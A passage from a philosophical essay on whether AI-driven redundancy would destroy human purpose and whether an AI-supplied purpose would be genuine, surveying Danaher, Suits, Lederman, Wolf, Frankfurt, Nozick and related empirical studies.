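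Danaher identifies three trends that could have this effect. Job losses would close one of the main arenas in which people provide for others and develop virtues. Governments are also handing decisions to algorithms. When an official refuses someone welfare payments because an algorithm has flagged possible fraud, and doesn't understand why it did, Danaher considers the official little more than a "rubber stamp". And people are handing their private decisions to software that finds them a partner or prompts them to exercise. Danaher accepts that losing any one arena might do no harm, since people who no longer have to drive can put their energy into something better, but he sees a danger that all the main arenas will shrink together.

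His case is weakest on private life, which would matter most once people had lost their agency elsewhere, because an app that keeps reminding someone to go running still leaves the running to them. He also calls a basic income "agency-denying" in some ways, because people would receive their living without producing anything for it. That seems hasty, since many people who live on pensions run their local charities.

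Still, the argument applies fairly well to an AI cure for lost purpose. Someone whose sense of purpose depends on a machine adjusting their brain or arranging their week receives well-being much as Danaher's moral patients do. If agency is like a muscle, each successful treatment could leave them a little less able to manage without the next. This is probably the best reason to think AI help would deepen the loss, although it rests on an analogy and on Danaher's extrapolation from existing trends.

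Early reports from heavy users are mixed. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes people who had built AI deeply into their daily lives, many of whom felt that it had increased their agency. One of them, Travis, was relieved to have help with data analysis, but he also described having to stop himself from asking a chatbot for help with a simple sum. Many others feared becoming dependent. The researchers chose committed users, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. People may also misjudge their own abilities. Still, the study is evidence against the claim that AI's help always leaves people feeling less capable of acting.

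### Choosing for oneself

Existentialist philosophers are concerned with the choice of an aim as much as with the work of pursuing it. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the fighting, but his mother lived with him and had no one else. Sartre told him he was free and must choose. He thought no moral theory could settle the matter, and that going to an adviser wouldn't avoid the choice, because someone who consults a priest has picked that priest and already knows more or less what he will say.

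An AI could tell the student much that Sartre couldn't. It might predict how his mother would cope, or even which option he would take. He would still have to decide whether to act on what it told him, and on Sartre's view this would be true even if the AI were a perfect adviser.

This supports only a thin form of the weaker conclusion. A person who takes up an aim that an AI suggested has still made a choice, and nothing in Sartre's story shows that the suggestion spoiled it. Many people also don't experience their deepest purposes as choices. A mother doesn't usually decide to care about her baby, and religious believers often speak of a calling. If unchosen purposes can be genuine, an existentialist needs another reason to reject one that came from a machine.

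Psychologists have tested a more modest idea, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. According to the theory, people do well when they satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that one acts willingly and endorses what one does), competence (feeling effective), and relatedness (feeling connected to other people).

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on rewards. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 of them in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. In a typical experiment, people received a reward for an activity, and researchers measured how much they went on doing it when they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part, finishing or doing well reduced this by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations, while praise increased it by 0.33. Deci and Ryan argue that people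 experience many rewards as control, which weakens their sense of autonomy, but take praise as a sign that they are competent. Other psychologists have argued that rewards do harm only under narrower conditions.

Choice has a similar effect. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson combined 41 studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (2008) and found that giving people a choice raised their motivation by about 0.30 standard deviations. Oddly, choices that made no difference to the task, such as which colour of pen to use, had a larger effect than choices about the task itself.

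That last result makes the theory harder to use against AI. If picking a pen can make people feel more autonomous, an AI could satisfy the need for autonomy without giving them much real control. It could also set tasks at the right level and praise people when they succeed, as Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose. People can also accept help and still be autonomous in this sense. For example, a patient who willingly relies on her doctor is acting autonomously. The theory gives a good reason to expect a controlling AI to do harm, but experiments with AI tools are more direct evidence of how ordinary assistance affects motivation.

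Frank Martela, Ryan and Michael Steger (2018), in *Meaningfulness as Satisfaction of Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence*, found that people's sense of doing good for others was linked to felt meaning independently of autonomy, competence and relatedness. An AI would have more trouble giving people this sense. As with the ikigai-9 statements about being needed, it might often be able to do so only by deceiving them.

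### Existential unemployment

People can also feel free and competent while doing something that no longer has much point. In *All Play and No Work?* (2025), the philosopher Gary O'Brien argues that losing work people value for its own sake, like science, philosophy and art, to AI would be a different problem from losing merely useful work, and harder to solve. He calls this problem existential unemployment.

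O'Brien thinks AI could do this damage in two ways. It could reduce people's incentives to do such work, so that fewer learned how, which might lead to a "great deskilling of humanity". Even if people kept doing it, the mere existence of systems that could do the work more efficiently would undermine its meaning and value.

The claim about mere existence probably depends on the practical side of research and art, which many of the activities Bostrom discusses share. If research were worth doing only for its own sake, it wouldn't matter that a machine is quicker, just as a faster way to reach the end of a song wouldn't be a reason to stop singing. But a biologist who enjoys the puzzle also wants to find out how a cell works, and perhaps wants the world to know something that it wouldn't have known without her. If a machine could settle the question this afternoon, her ten-year project would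 become a slow way of finding out. If the answer would help to treat a disease, people could die because she insisted on finding it herself.

In *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) regards achievement as the core value of work. He defines it as the exercise of human powers in meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end, and thinks it is more valuable the harder the challenge and the worthier the end. He suspects that if governments protected jobs by restricting AI, the people in them would be haunted by a sense of pointlessness, like people in the unnecessary jobs that the Soviet state created.

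In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models workers who value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. If a machine could do nine-tenths of the good a nurse does, her patients would benefit from her as much as before, but the difference she makes would shrink to the remaining tenth, even if the hospital never bought the machine. When wages can adjust, the hospital has to pay more to fill her job, and a machine that could not have competed with her at the old wage may now replace her. Gans shows that an invention can be profitable for its developer while leaving people worse off overall. But he assumes that workers care about the difference they make, and his model can't establish how much they care.

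If people cared only about being irreplaceable, many jobs would already be nearly meaningless. When a hospital appoints a surgeon, the runner-up would usually have done almost as well, and few surgeons seem troubled by this. A defender of O'Brien could reply that the runner-up is another person with other things to do, so surgeons as a group are still needed, and each can take pride in doing a share of the work. If machines were capable enough, nobody would have to do any of it. I find this reply fairly convincing, but it implies that people mind human beings in general becoming redundant more than they mind being replaceable themselves, which isn't quite what Gans's model describes.

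Others worry about the loss of distinction. In Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, Gregory Conti describes the goal of the leading AI companies as a world in which skill and effort are irrelevant, so nobody can stand out through them. A colleague of his replies in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI may dull the minds of the lazy but may also inspire the ambitious to do unprecedented work in science and art. That is plausible as long as people with AI can do work that AI can't do alone. Under deep redundancy, the ambitious could still compete with one another, as chess players do, but they wouldn't be adding to human knowledge.

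O'Brien rejects the "utopia of games" that Danaher and the philosopher Bernard Suits defend, and concludes that the threat to meaning gives people some reason to slow the development of AI. Banning only the use of a finished system would come too late if its mere existence does the damage. Cordasco and Véliz (2025) argue in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* that even shielding humanity from AI would ultimately fail to protect people's self-esteem and the meaning they find in their occupations.

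### Friction and real stakes

In the recent essay *Against Frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht similarly argue, in less technical terms, that AI's greatest strength, removing friction from work and relationships, is also a liability. When a system puts the outcome before the process, they say, people lose the struggles that teach them, the loneliness that leads them to connect with others and the labour that makes their lives meaningful.

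The point about teaching is the easiest to accept, since a student who has an AI write her essays doesn't learn to write. Every's *In the AI Age, Making Things Difficult Is Deliberate* extends this to taste. Its author, drawing on years in studios and workshops, believes people can acquire taste only through repeated practice. But these are reasons to value difficulty as a means of learning, and the brain editing that Bostrom imagines would make that difficulty unnecessary.

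Friction would then have to be valuable in itself. In *What is creativity without sweat and tears?* (2025), the Harvard Gazette asked philosophers and psychiatrists whether people can find meaning in art that took no effort to produce. Bradford thinks difficulty of any kind, not just in art, can have value of its own, but she doesn't think people should make their lives harder whenever they can. Washing all one's clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, but most people have better ones to pursue. Her qualification matters because much of the friction that AI removes comes from chores like laundry rather than from pursuits like mountaineering.

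The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo is more concerned with whether human lives still matter. *Curing cancer won’t redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% were worried about AI causing job losses, and polling in which people preferred creating well-paid jobs to direct income support. She concludes that people fear losing agency, status and a social role as well as a wage. AI companies that promise to cure cancer are therefore offering a material good to people who fear a different kind of loss. Teslo admires the fight against disease, but thinks a vague promise of cures would not be worth permanently downgrading most people's existence.

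The polls show that people want jobs, but not that they would refuse a cure to keep them, and parents whose child has leukaemia would probably give up their jobs for one immediately. Her essay also raises a difficulty for the view that purpose needs real stakes. The stakes in medical research are high because people suffer and die without it. The food-bank manager had a purpose because families in her town were going hungry, and no one, including her, would want them to go hungry again just to give her something to do. The need for real stakes may explain why a world without such problems would feel empty, but it is a poor reason to leave them unsolved.

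### Teachers and therapists

The argument from agency seems too broad, because it would also apply to help from other people. A piano teacher chooses the pieces, corrects the fingering and sometimes talks a pupil out of giving up. The pupil might never have played without her, but the playing is still the pupil's own. Therapists help people regain a sense of purpose, and few people would say that the purpose belongs to the therapist. If human help can leave a person's agency intact, it is hard to see why an AI's help must destroy it.

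The natural reply is that teachers and therapists work through the other person's effort. The pupil still has to practise, and she learns more about how to produce the sound she wants, so her playing meets Bradford's conditions better than before. Her playing would not improve in this way if the teacher played the recital for her. Viktor Frankl made a similar distinction in therapy when he compared his role to that of an eye specialist, who helps people see the world for themselves, rather than a painter, who shows them the world as he sees it.

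This reply saves the argument by limiting it to cases where an AI acts in someone's place. When the AI contributes to something the person then does, the result can still be the person's own doing. So the argument counts against an AI that installs a feeling of purpose or does a person's work for them, but it doesn't rule out one that teaches or counsels.

A superhuman teacher wouldn't necessarily discourage people, since piano teachers nearly always play better than their pupils, and pupils put up with it. A more serious difference is that an AI teacher would always be available. A piano pupil with a weekly lesson has to work out the difficult bars alone on the other six days. An AI could both teach a task and do it, so its users would have to keep deciding not to let it do the task, as Travis did with a simple sum. A designer could build an AI to hold back, but users might then switch to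 one that didn't.

Teachers also usually prepare people for work that others need them to do. A medical student puts up with years of correction because she will one day treat patients her professors won't be there to treat. An AI could teach the food-bank manager's granddaughter medicine just as patiently, and what she learned would be her own. But however well it taught her, no patients would need her.

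## The case that people would find purpose without being needed

The granddaughter might not mind. She could study medicine because the body fascinated her, much as people now study Latin, or ignore medicine and spend her twenties singing in a choir and climbing a difficult mountain. Some writers expect most people in her position to find purpose in pursuits like these. They accept that machines may leave people with nothing useful to do, but they deny that people would then lack purpose, so they see little need for an AI therapist.

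Research and history give this view some support. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2023) reviewed research on the link between work and meaning and found it far less clear than people usually suppose. The link differs between workers and has changed over time. Susskind speculates that people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which for now is work. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* gives the example of 18th-century aristocrats, who did no paid work and did not look to work for meaning. They had servants and tenants beneath them, and some had countries to govern, so they weren't redundant in the way everyone might become. But their example suggests that people can go without a job and not feel that anything is missing.

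### A life of games

Under deep redundancy, people would need aims that a machine couldn't achieve for them, and the philosopher Bernard Suits thought games would provide them. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue about games and utopia, he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His earlier paper *What Is a Game?* defined it more fully as trying to bring about a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow.

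A golfer, for example, is trying to get a small ball into a hole. Suits calls this the "prelusory goal", meaning a goal that comes before the game, since anyone could understand it without having heard of golf. The "constitutive rules" forbid the easy ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball to the hole, and require the golfer to hit it there with clubs, past sand and water. These obstacles are unnecessary because only the rules make anyone face them. The golfer accepts the rules because without them there would be no golf, and Suits calls this acceptance the "lusory attitude". A prisoner who hit balls round the course only because his guards threatened him would lack this attitude, because his attempt would not be voluntary.

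A robot that dropped a ball into all eighteen holes would not help a golfer, just as a helicopter does not help someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot. Lederman thinks the word "games" is misleading and prefers "artificial projects", which include learning a piano piece, training for a marathon and even the race to the South Pole.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) proposes a way of life based on Suits's idea. Danaher argues that work is "structurally bad". He accepts that many people like their jobs, but thinks each person's sensible decision to take one helps sustain a system that is bad for most workers. In his view, employers have arbitrary power over them, jobs are becoming less secure, and work takes over their time and attention. Automation could end that system, but machines capable of ending it would probably take over science and charity too, so people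 couldn't count on spending their new leisure on those. Danaher once hoped that people could keep up with the machines by using technology to enhance their abilities. He now thinks this might never work, and that if it did, it might draw people back into the jobs they had escaped.

His alternative is "withdrawal", in which people would leave production, discovery and the relief of suffering to machines and devote themselves to family, friends and games. He takes the idea partly from the *hikikomori*, the half a million or so young Japanese people who have shut themselves away at home, but he doesn't recommend their solitude. He adds to Suits's definition of a game that it must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know it. Winning doesn't feed anyone or add to human knowledge, but the players' skills, friendships and disappointments are still real.

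Danaher's best argument that people could flourish like this comes from craft. A chess master or a furniture-maker spends years learning to do something difficult and takes great satisfaction in doing it well, and the need to make money often gets in the way. Nobody now needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, so forging one is already close to a game. The craft example isn't quite as helpful as Danaher suggests, because a furniture-maker usually wants somebody to use the table, and would lose some of the satisfaction if nobody cared whether it stood up. Chess is a better example, and so are amateur sports leagues, whose members, he points out, turn up every week with no prospect of fame.

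Danaher also defends idleness, arguing that people who don't have to please a market or an employer are freer to live as they choose. That may well be a good life, but a contentedly idle person may have no purpose.

Even sympathetic philosophers doubt that games could replace everything. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, Danaher discusses Thomas Hurka, who finds two kinds of value in games. They let people achieve something complicated, and they let people value a process for its own sake, because the goal is worth nothing in itself. But because the goal is worth nothing, Hurka thinks winning a game is worth less than an equally difficult success that does great good, and that athletes deserve less honour than great medical researchers. Danaher replies that work like medical research makes most sense in an imperfect world, where people still fall ill. In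 his chapter, he also argues that people may have a duty to let machines take over some tasks. If self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could become true of surgery.

### Enough meaning without play

Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree that automation would cut people off from achievement but don't think games would make up for it. They imagine that the gods let Sisyphus stop once he has rolled his stone uphill a million and one times. He would then have a goal and an artificial obstacle, like a golfer, but they doubt that this would make his task meaningful. The comparison is a little unfair to Suits, because Sisyphus is serving a sentence and so lacks the lusory attitude. If he had chosen the task, he would be more like an endurance athlete. Still, on the hybrid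 view, which they favour, it matters whether rolling a stone is worth caring about, and Danaher's triviality condition makes it harder to argue that it is.

Knell and Rüther argue that life without paid work would lose some specific sources of meaning but could still be sufficiently meaningful. They propose sharing out part-time jobs in care and teaching, so that everyone could do some good for other people. In the rest of their time, people could find meaning in understanding science and art that they had not produced. Following a difficult theory or understanding a symphony takes effort. Knell and Rüther think philosophers have neglected this source of meaning because they concentrate on what people make.

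Knell and Rüther's case for jobs in care depends on their assumption that machines will never have consciousness or empathy and so can't adequately replace people. Under deep redundancy, machines would look after patients and pupils better than people could, and people would have to rely on science and art for meaning. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, contains an objection to relying heavily on passive enjoyment, based on the Aristotelian view that people flourish by cultivating excellence of character and intellect. This objection applies more to a life of watching films than to a life of study, since study cultivates the intellect. Knell and Rüther concede, however, that people with little interest in caring or learning would find less meaning than others.

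### Grieving for useful work

Lederman also ends up hopeful, though much against his inclinations. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of life's great prizes. Discoveries are scarce, because nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen. If machines made all the remaining discoveries, people could no longer devote their lives to discovery, and anyone who values it for its own sake might call that an irreparable loss.

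Lederman gives up this argument after considering penicillin. If it turned out that an alien had discovered the drug thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he would still have relieved enormous suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of the joy it gives the discoverer, the understanding itself, or the practical problem it solves, and not because it came first.

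Lederman's example works only because the alien kept the drug to itself. If it had left a supply in every hospital, Fleming would have saved nobody. A machine that discovers a drug will presumably share it, so a human researcher who finds the same drug later may still feel the joy and gain the understanding, but won't have saved the lives. The example therefore shows that people can do without being first, but not that they can do without making a difference.

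Lederman next considers the loss of service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks service, unlike discovery, is good in itself, and that nurses, teachers and bankers all make their own lives better by providing it. He finds this idea in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where the manager of a robot factory promises a world without toil and his engineer replies that there was something good in service. If machines met every important need, that good would disappear, and Lederman thinks everyone should agree that some value would be lost. He disagrees with the pessimists only when they say that nothing could compensate for it.

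Lederman argues that pessimists overlook how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself, wrote a post praising "lying flat", and many overworked young people in China took up the idea. Lederman also suspects that people who lament the end of needed work, including the young Karl Marx, have mistaken the values they were raised with for fundamental human values. He sees a kind of narcissism in regretting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. That is a fair criticism of anyone who wants the suffering to continue, but a pessimist can be delighted that nobody is ill and still believe that former nurses have lost something nothing else can replace.

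Lederman's conclusion therefore depends mainly on whether the goods that remained would be greater. He lists love of family and friends, travel as far as Mars, art better than any human has made, and artificial projects. He adds "self-fashioning", which means becoming a particular person with one's own patience, humour and tastes. No machine could take this over, because a character it designed would not be self-made.

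Love is harder to protect, and Lederman admits that Bostrom may be right about parents and AI nannies. But he suspects that in small matters, the value of looking after one another could outweigh doing it badly. Many people would rank their family above their job, which supports how he weighs the two, although they partly value family life because they are useful to their family. One reader objected that most people couldn't find real meaning in games and hobbies. Lederman replied that academics may be worse at this than other people because they love their jobs.

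Lederman would still grieve if people's work were no longer needed. His wife's parents live in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where dialects differ from village to village. Chestnuts were once so important there that one village named a street lined with chestnut trees "bread street". Young people no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Lederman thinks it reasonable to grieve for this, but even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects the end of needed work to be a similar loss. In a comment below the essay, he said he wanted to show that many people's dislike of such a future comes from personal grief, not from a well-founded belief that it would be worse.

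### More meaning than people can handle

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, told an audience at Google DeepMind in July that people would be "drenched in meaning" for a long time and that it would exhaust them. He expects AI to force them to rebuild every institution, from think tanks to governments, which they could do well or very badly. He thinks the rebuilding will take much longer than a year or two, but less than the forty years the United States took to distribute electricity optimally. Meanwhile, he expects many people to work gathering data for AI systems or taking part in experiments, and young people to work especially hard for fear of falling behind.

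Cowen mostly predicts that people will still be needed. He rejects the idea of mass unemployment and places a life of playing the flute and petting sheep in "some very distant future". He also infers rather quickly that drama will give people meaning. Someone who has to master a new AI model every few weeks may be busy, anxious and convinced that it is all pointless.

Two of his predictions, however, could hold even under deep redundancy. He thinks people will still care that a human wrote a song or a work of philosophy. He also expects them to insist on debating for themselves where political legitimacy lies, even if machines can debate it better. People would then have things to do because other people wanted a human to do them.

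In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, the writer David Chapman (2026) considers what people would find meaningful if superintelligence could do everything better than they can and had solved all their problems. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. Chapman points out that particular meanings fade all the time. A love affair or a public quarrel that once seemed momentous stops mattering, and something else replaces it. He believes work is meaningful only for a minority, while many others like the company but not the tasks. A greatly improved version of village life could keep the company without the tedium, and people might find that world more meaningful than this one. It would be less like the villages of the past than it sounds, though, because their inhabitants had to bring in a harvest together.

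Chapman also argues that searching for meaning is self-defeating, because meaning exists only here and now, and people who look for it in a hoped-for future overlook the meaning in front of them. If he is right, a system that kept measuring someone's sense of purpose to raise it, as Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose, might make things worse. But his advice suits felt meaning better than purpose, because having an aim, even in golf, involves hoping for something that hasn't happened yet.

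### Purposes with a history

Scripter accepts Susskind's point that the link between work and meaning depends on the person and the period, but he thinks it offers little comfort to people who lose their work. Most of them have lived in a society that revolves around jobs and have built their lives accordingly. For Scripter, meaning is "thick" because it comes from attachments formed over many years. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so central to someone's life that it helps give it meaning. People can't simply decide to have a different one. He also adapts the philosopher Michael Cholbi's theory of grief, in which a death disrupts the survivor's sense of who they are, to argue that losing a career can do the same.

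Suppose self-driving lorries replace long-haul truckers within a few years. Scripter calls the sudden end of a driver's way of life a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of trucking altogether a "meaning wipe". The driver has little time to adjust, and he can't drive for another firm because the whole occupation is gone. Music or sport might be an excellent source of meaning for somebody else, but he may have neither the training nor the interest, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem. He may also come to see himself as a failure while most people still work.

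This is a good reply to anyone who would tell the driver to take up golf. It also shows why the number of other worthwhile activities doesn't settle the matter. A widow may be very happy in a second marriage, but it doesn't make up for her first husband's death. Likewise, the driver might come to love choral singing and still miss driving.

But Scripter's argument covers only the period in which machines are taking over work that society still treats as central. He accepts Lederman's suggestion that later generations may have nothing to lament, and his own theory helps explain why. If meaning comes from attachments that people form over a lifetime, the granddaughter could find as much of it in thirty years of choral singing as the driver did in thirty years on the road.

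The difficult period could still outlast one generation. Scripter quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who warns against presuming that most of the current generation, or perhaps even the next, would adapt seamlessly. If AI kept improving, it might also wipe out the pursuits people took up in place of work, so they would have to start again several times. Games should be safer than most pursuits, but not completely safe. Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, retired after losing to Google's AlphaGo and said the defeat had felt like the collapse of his entire world. But Lederman notes that chess has never been more popular, even though a computer beat Garry Kasparov more than twenty years ago.

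If Lederman is right about service, one loss would be permanent. The granddaughter's life would lack the good of meeting other people's needs, even if she was contented, just as the children of Val Camonica lack words for chestnuts but have never missed those words. A subjectivist has no reason to call this a loss of meaning for her, since she never cared about being needed. An objectivist has reason to call it one, and would ask whether the things she cares about instead are worth as much.

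Lederman thinks a world without needed work could be better overall, but that is a judgement about humanity as a whole. A 55-year-old trucker isn't helped by his granddaughter having a good life. Lederman isn't sure that he himself could adapt. He can imagine wonderful lives full of love, art and games, but he wouldn't know how to be proud of living one, because his parents raised him to meet real needs. For people like him, the loss could last the rest of their lives, and they might want an AI's help even if their grandchildren never did.

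## Whether a purpose supplied by an AI would be real

Suppose one of these people accepts an AI's help and it works. He wakes up eager to start the day and knows what he wants to do with it. He has a purpose again in the plain sense, wherever it came from. People who call such a purpose fake usually mean that a life spent on it would feel meaningful without being so. Philosophers debated a very similar case decades before anyone expected a machine to cause it.

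### Sisyphus and the merciful gods

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it reaches the top it rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor, in his book *Good and Evil*, calls this a perfect image of a meaningless existence. He argues that it is meaningless because nothing ever comes of the work, not because of the pain and effort, since carrying a pebble up and down for ever would be no better. If Sisyphus rolled up a series of stones that stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple, the labour would have a point.

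Taylor then changes the story. The gods put a substance into Sisyphus's veins that gives him an insatiable desire to roll stones. As soon as he gets one to the top, he is restless to start on another. Nothing outside him has changed and no temple gets built, so Taylor at first says that the life is as meaningless as before. Taylor later decides that he dismissed this life too quickly. It now has a meaning for Sisyphus, an irrational one that he owes to a drug, but "a meaning nevertheless".

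Taylor even prefers this meaning to the meaning that finishing a temple would provide. A Sisyphus who hated the labour but finished the temple would have eternity to look at it and nothing left to do, which Taylor describes as infinite boredom. A solved world might be like that temple. But Taylor's comparison leaves out a Sisyphus who enjoys building and then builds a second temple. It shows that a finished result isn't enough for a good life, but not whether results matter.

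His comparison with ordinary life is more persuasive. Birds fly round the globe each year so that other birds can do the same after them. People build farms that fall into ruin and raise children who start again. From a distance all this looks like stone-rolling, but the family on the farm didn't need to ask what it was for, because they wanted to do it. If drives that people got from nature without choosing them can make their lives meaningful, it is hard to see why a drive that came from the gods, or from an AI, could not.

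The economist Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, also argues that meaning depends mainly on attitude. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care, listens to cassettes and photographs trees. She argues that his outlook makes his life meaningful and that the particular job doesn't matter. But the outlook she describes includes a sense of service to others, and Hirayama's work does serve the people who use the toilets. If nobody used them, his work would be much closer to that of Sisyphus.

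### Deluded or diminished

Susan Wolf thinks the drug leaves something missing. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), she says that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on that attraction. This adds a condition to the hybrid view, that people must create, protect or otherwise engage with what they love rather than only admire it from a distance.

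Wolf agrees with Taylor that fulfilment, the feeling of doing what one loves, is a great good. People put up with a lot of stress and disappointment for its sake. But if only the feeling mattered, it would make no difference what someone loved doing. She asks whether a life spent happily smoking pot, copying out *War and Peace* by hand or doting on a goldfish could be as good as possible.

She also suspects that the drug might make Sisyphus worse off. She can imagine only two ways for anyone to find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug deludes him into seeing something in the stones that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices that the task is futile. She thinks delusion is more likely, because finding something fulfilling, rather than just pleasant, partly means seeing it as good in its own right. Lying on a beach, for example, can be very pleasant, but people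 wouldn't call it fulfilling.

If Wolf is right, an AI could make someone feel fulfilled by a worthless task only by damaging their judgement. But there seems to be a third possibility, in which Sisyphus sees that nothing comes of the stones and loves rolling them anyway, as people love sudoku. Wolf could answer that this is pleasure and not fulfilment. Sisyphus would still have an aim that organised his whole life, though, and no false beliefs about it.

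An AI couldn't solve the problem by secretly making the task useful. Wolf imagines that the stones Sisyphus rolls happen to scare off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town. If he neither knows nor cares about the town, she doubts that this adds any meaning to his life. For the task to give his life meaning, he has to care about what makes it worthwhile.

Wolf cares about worth because people can look at their lives from outside, and they want to see something there that others could appreciate. They also want not to be alone. Someone who writes poems or fights injustice belongs to a community of people who value such things, even if he never meets them. Feeling that one has company isn't the same as having it, and Wolf thinks the same is true of meaning. An AI that supplied only the feeling of meaning would leave these wishes unsatisfied.

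The weak point of the hybrid view is the idea of worth, which Wolf admits she has no theory of. She counts usefulness in an activity's favour and mechanical routine against it, but she also accepts philosophy and basketball, which needn't be useful to anyone. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly objected that looking after a goldfish could fulfil a child with a mental disability, because it might stretch the child's abilities to their limit. If worth depends on a person's abilities, tasks that are trivial for a machine could still be worth a person's time.

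### Metz and Frankfurt

Thaddeus Metz and Harry Frankfurt each drop half of Wolf's view. Metz, a leading objectivist, drops the requirement of caring. In his book *Meaning in Life*, he argues that moral action, enquiry and creative work give life meaning in roughly the same way, because in each people use their reason to engage with the things on which much else in human life depends. Two examples are a doctor treating the sick and a physicist explaining the structure of matter. Metz defended the book against thirteen critics in *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* (2015).

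On this view, an AI that got a numb person back to worthwhile work would have succeeded even if the numbness stayed. Wolf would disagree, because she points to housewives, conscripts and assembly-line workers who know that their work is valuable but take no pride in it, and who reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning. An objectivist can say that these people lack happiness or fulfilment rather than meaning, but they might not accept that description.

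Frankfurt doesn't require that what we care about be worthwhile. He distinguishes caring about something from wanting it and from judging it valuable. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Reasons of Love*, he wants an ice cream for the pleasure of eating it, but getting one isn't important to him.

Frankfurt (2005) discusses how a desire becomes a person's own in *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*. People can step back from what they find in their minds and either accept or reject it. Suppose a loving father has a sudden urge to kill his son and recoils from it. The urge is real, but Frankfurt thinks it doesn't give the father even a weak reason to act, because he doesn't identify with it. When someone accepts a desire, even with weary resignation, it becomes theirs, and when it moves them they are acting for themselves.

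On this account, where a desire came from doesn't affect whether it is a person's own. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. Frankfurt disagrees. He thinks what matters is how we manage ourselves now, "not the story of how we came to be" in our present situation. So Sisyphus's desire is his own if he considers it and is content to have it, but alien to him if it drives him up the hill against his will. The same would be true of a desire that an AI had installed.

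This makes supplied purposes easier to accept, perhaps too easy. An AI that could install a desire to roll stones could presumably also install contentment with that desire. A person designed entirely by someone else would then pass Frankfurt's test. His defenders can reply that upbringing also shapes what people are content with. But parents can't choose exactly what a child will approve of, and children often grow up to reject what they were taught. A better test might be whether the person could still come to reject the desire, a possibility that a careful installer could have removed.

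### Testing the experience machine

Sisyphus knows that he is rolling stones, but other supplied purposes might depend on illusion. The standard test of whether that matters is Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined scientists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. In a 1989 version, she would stay in the machine for life and forget having entered it, and everyone else could have one too, so nobody outside would need her. Nozick expected people to refuse to enter, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel.

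Nozick also imagined two other devices, according to the *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*. A transformation machine would turn people into the sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result they wanted in the world. Nozick thought people would still hold back from using them, because they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. These devices resemble advanced AI more closely than the experience machine does. Changing someone's aims directly would be a kind of transformation, and under deep redundancy everyone would own something like a result machine.

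The philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original question to 79 students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 preferred reality to the machine. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break.

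Felipe De Brigard reasoned that if people refuse the experience machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it on discovering that they have been inside all along. He told students that this was their situation and varied what each group heard about life outside. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

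De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The 54% figure is fairer to compare with the 84% who refuse Nozick's machine than the 13% sometimes used, because those 13% would be leaving for prison. Even 54% is far below 84%. But the experiment was small, with about two dozen students in each group, and De Brigard never asked any of them Nozick's own question.

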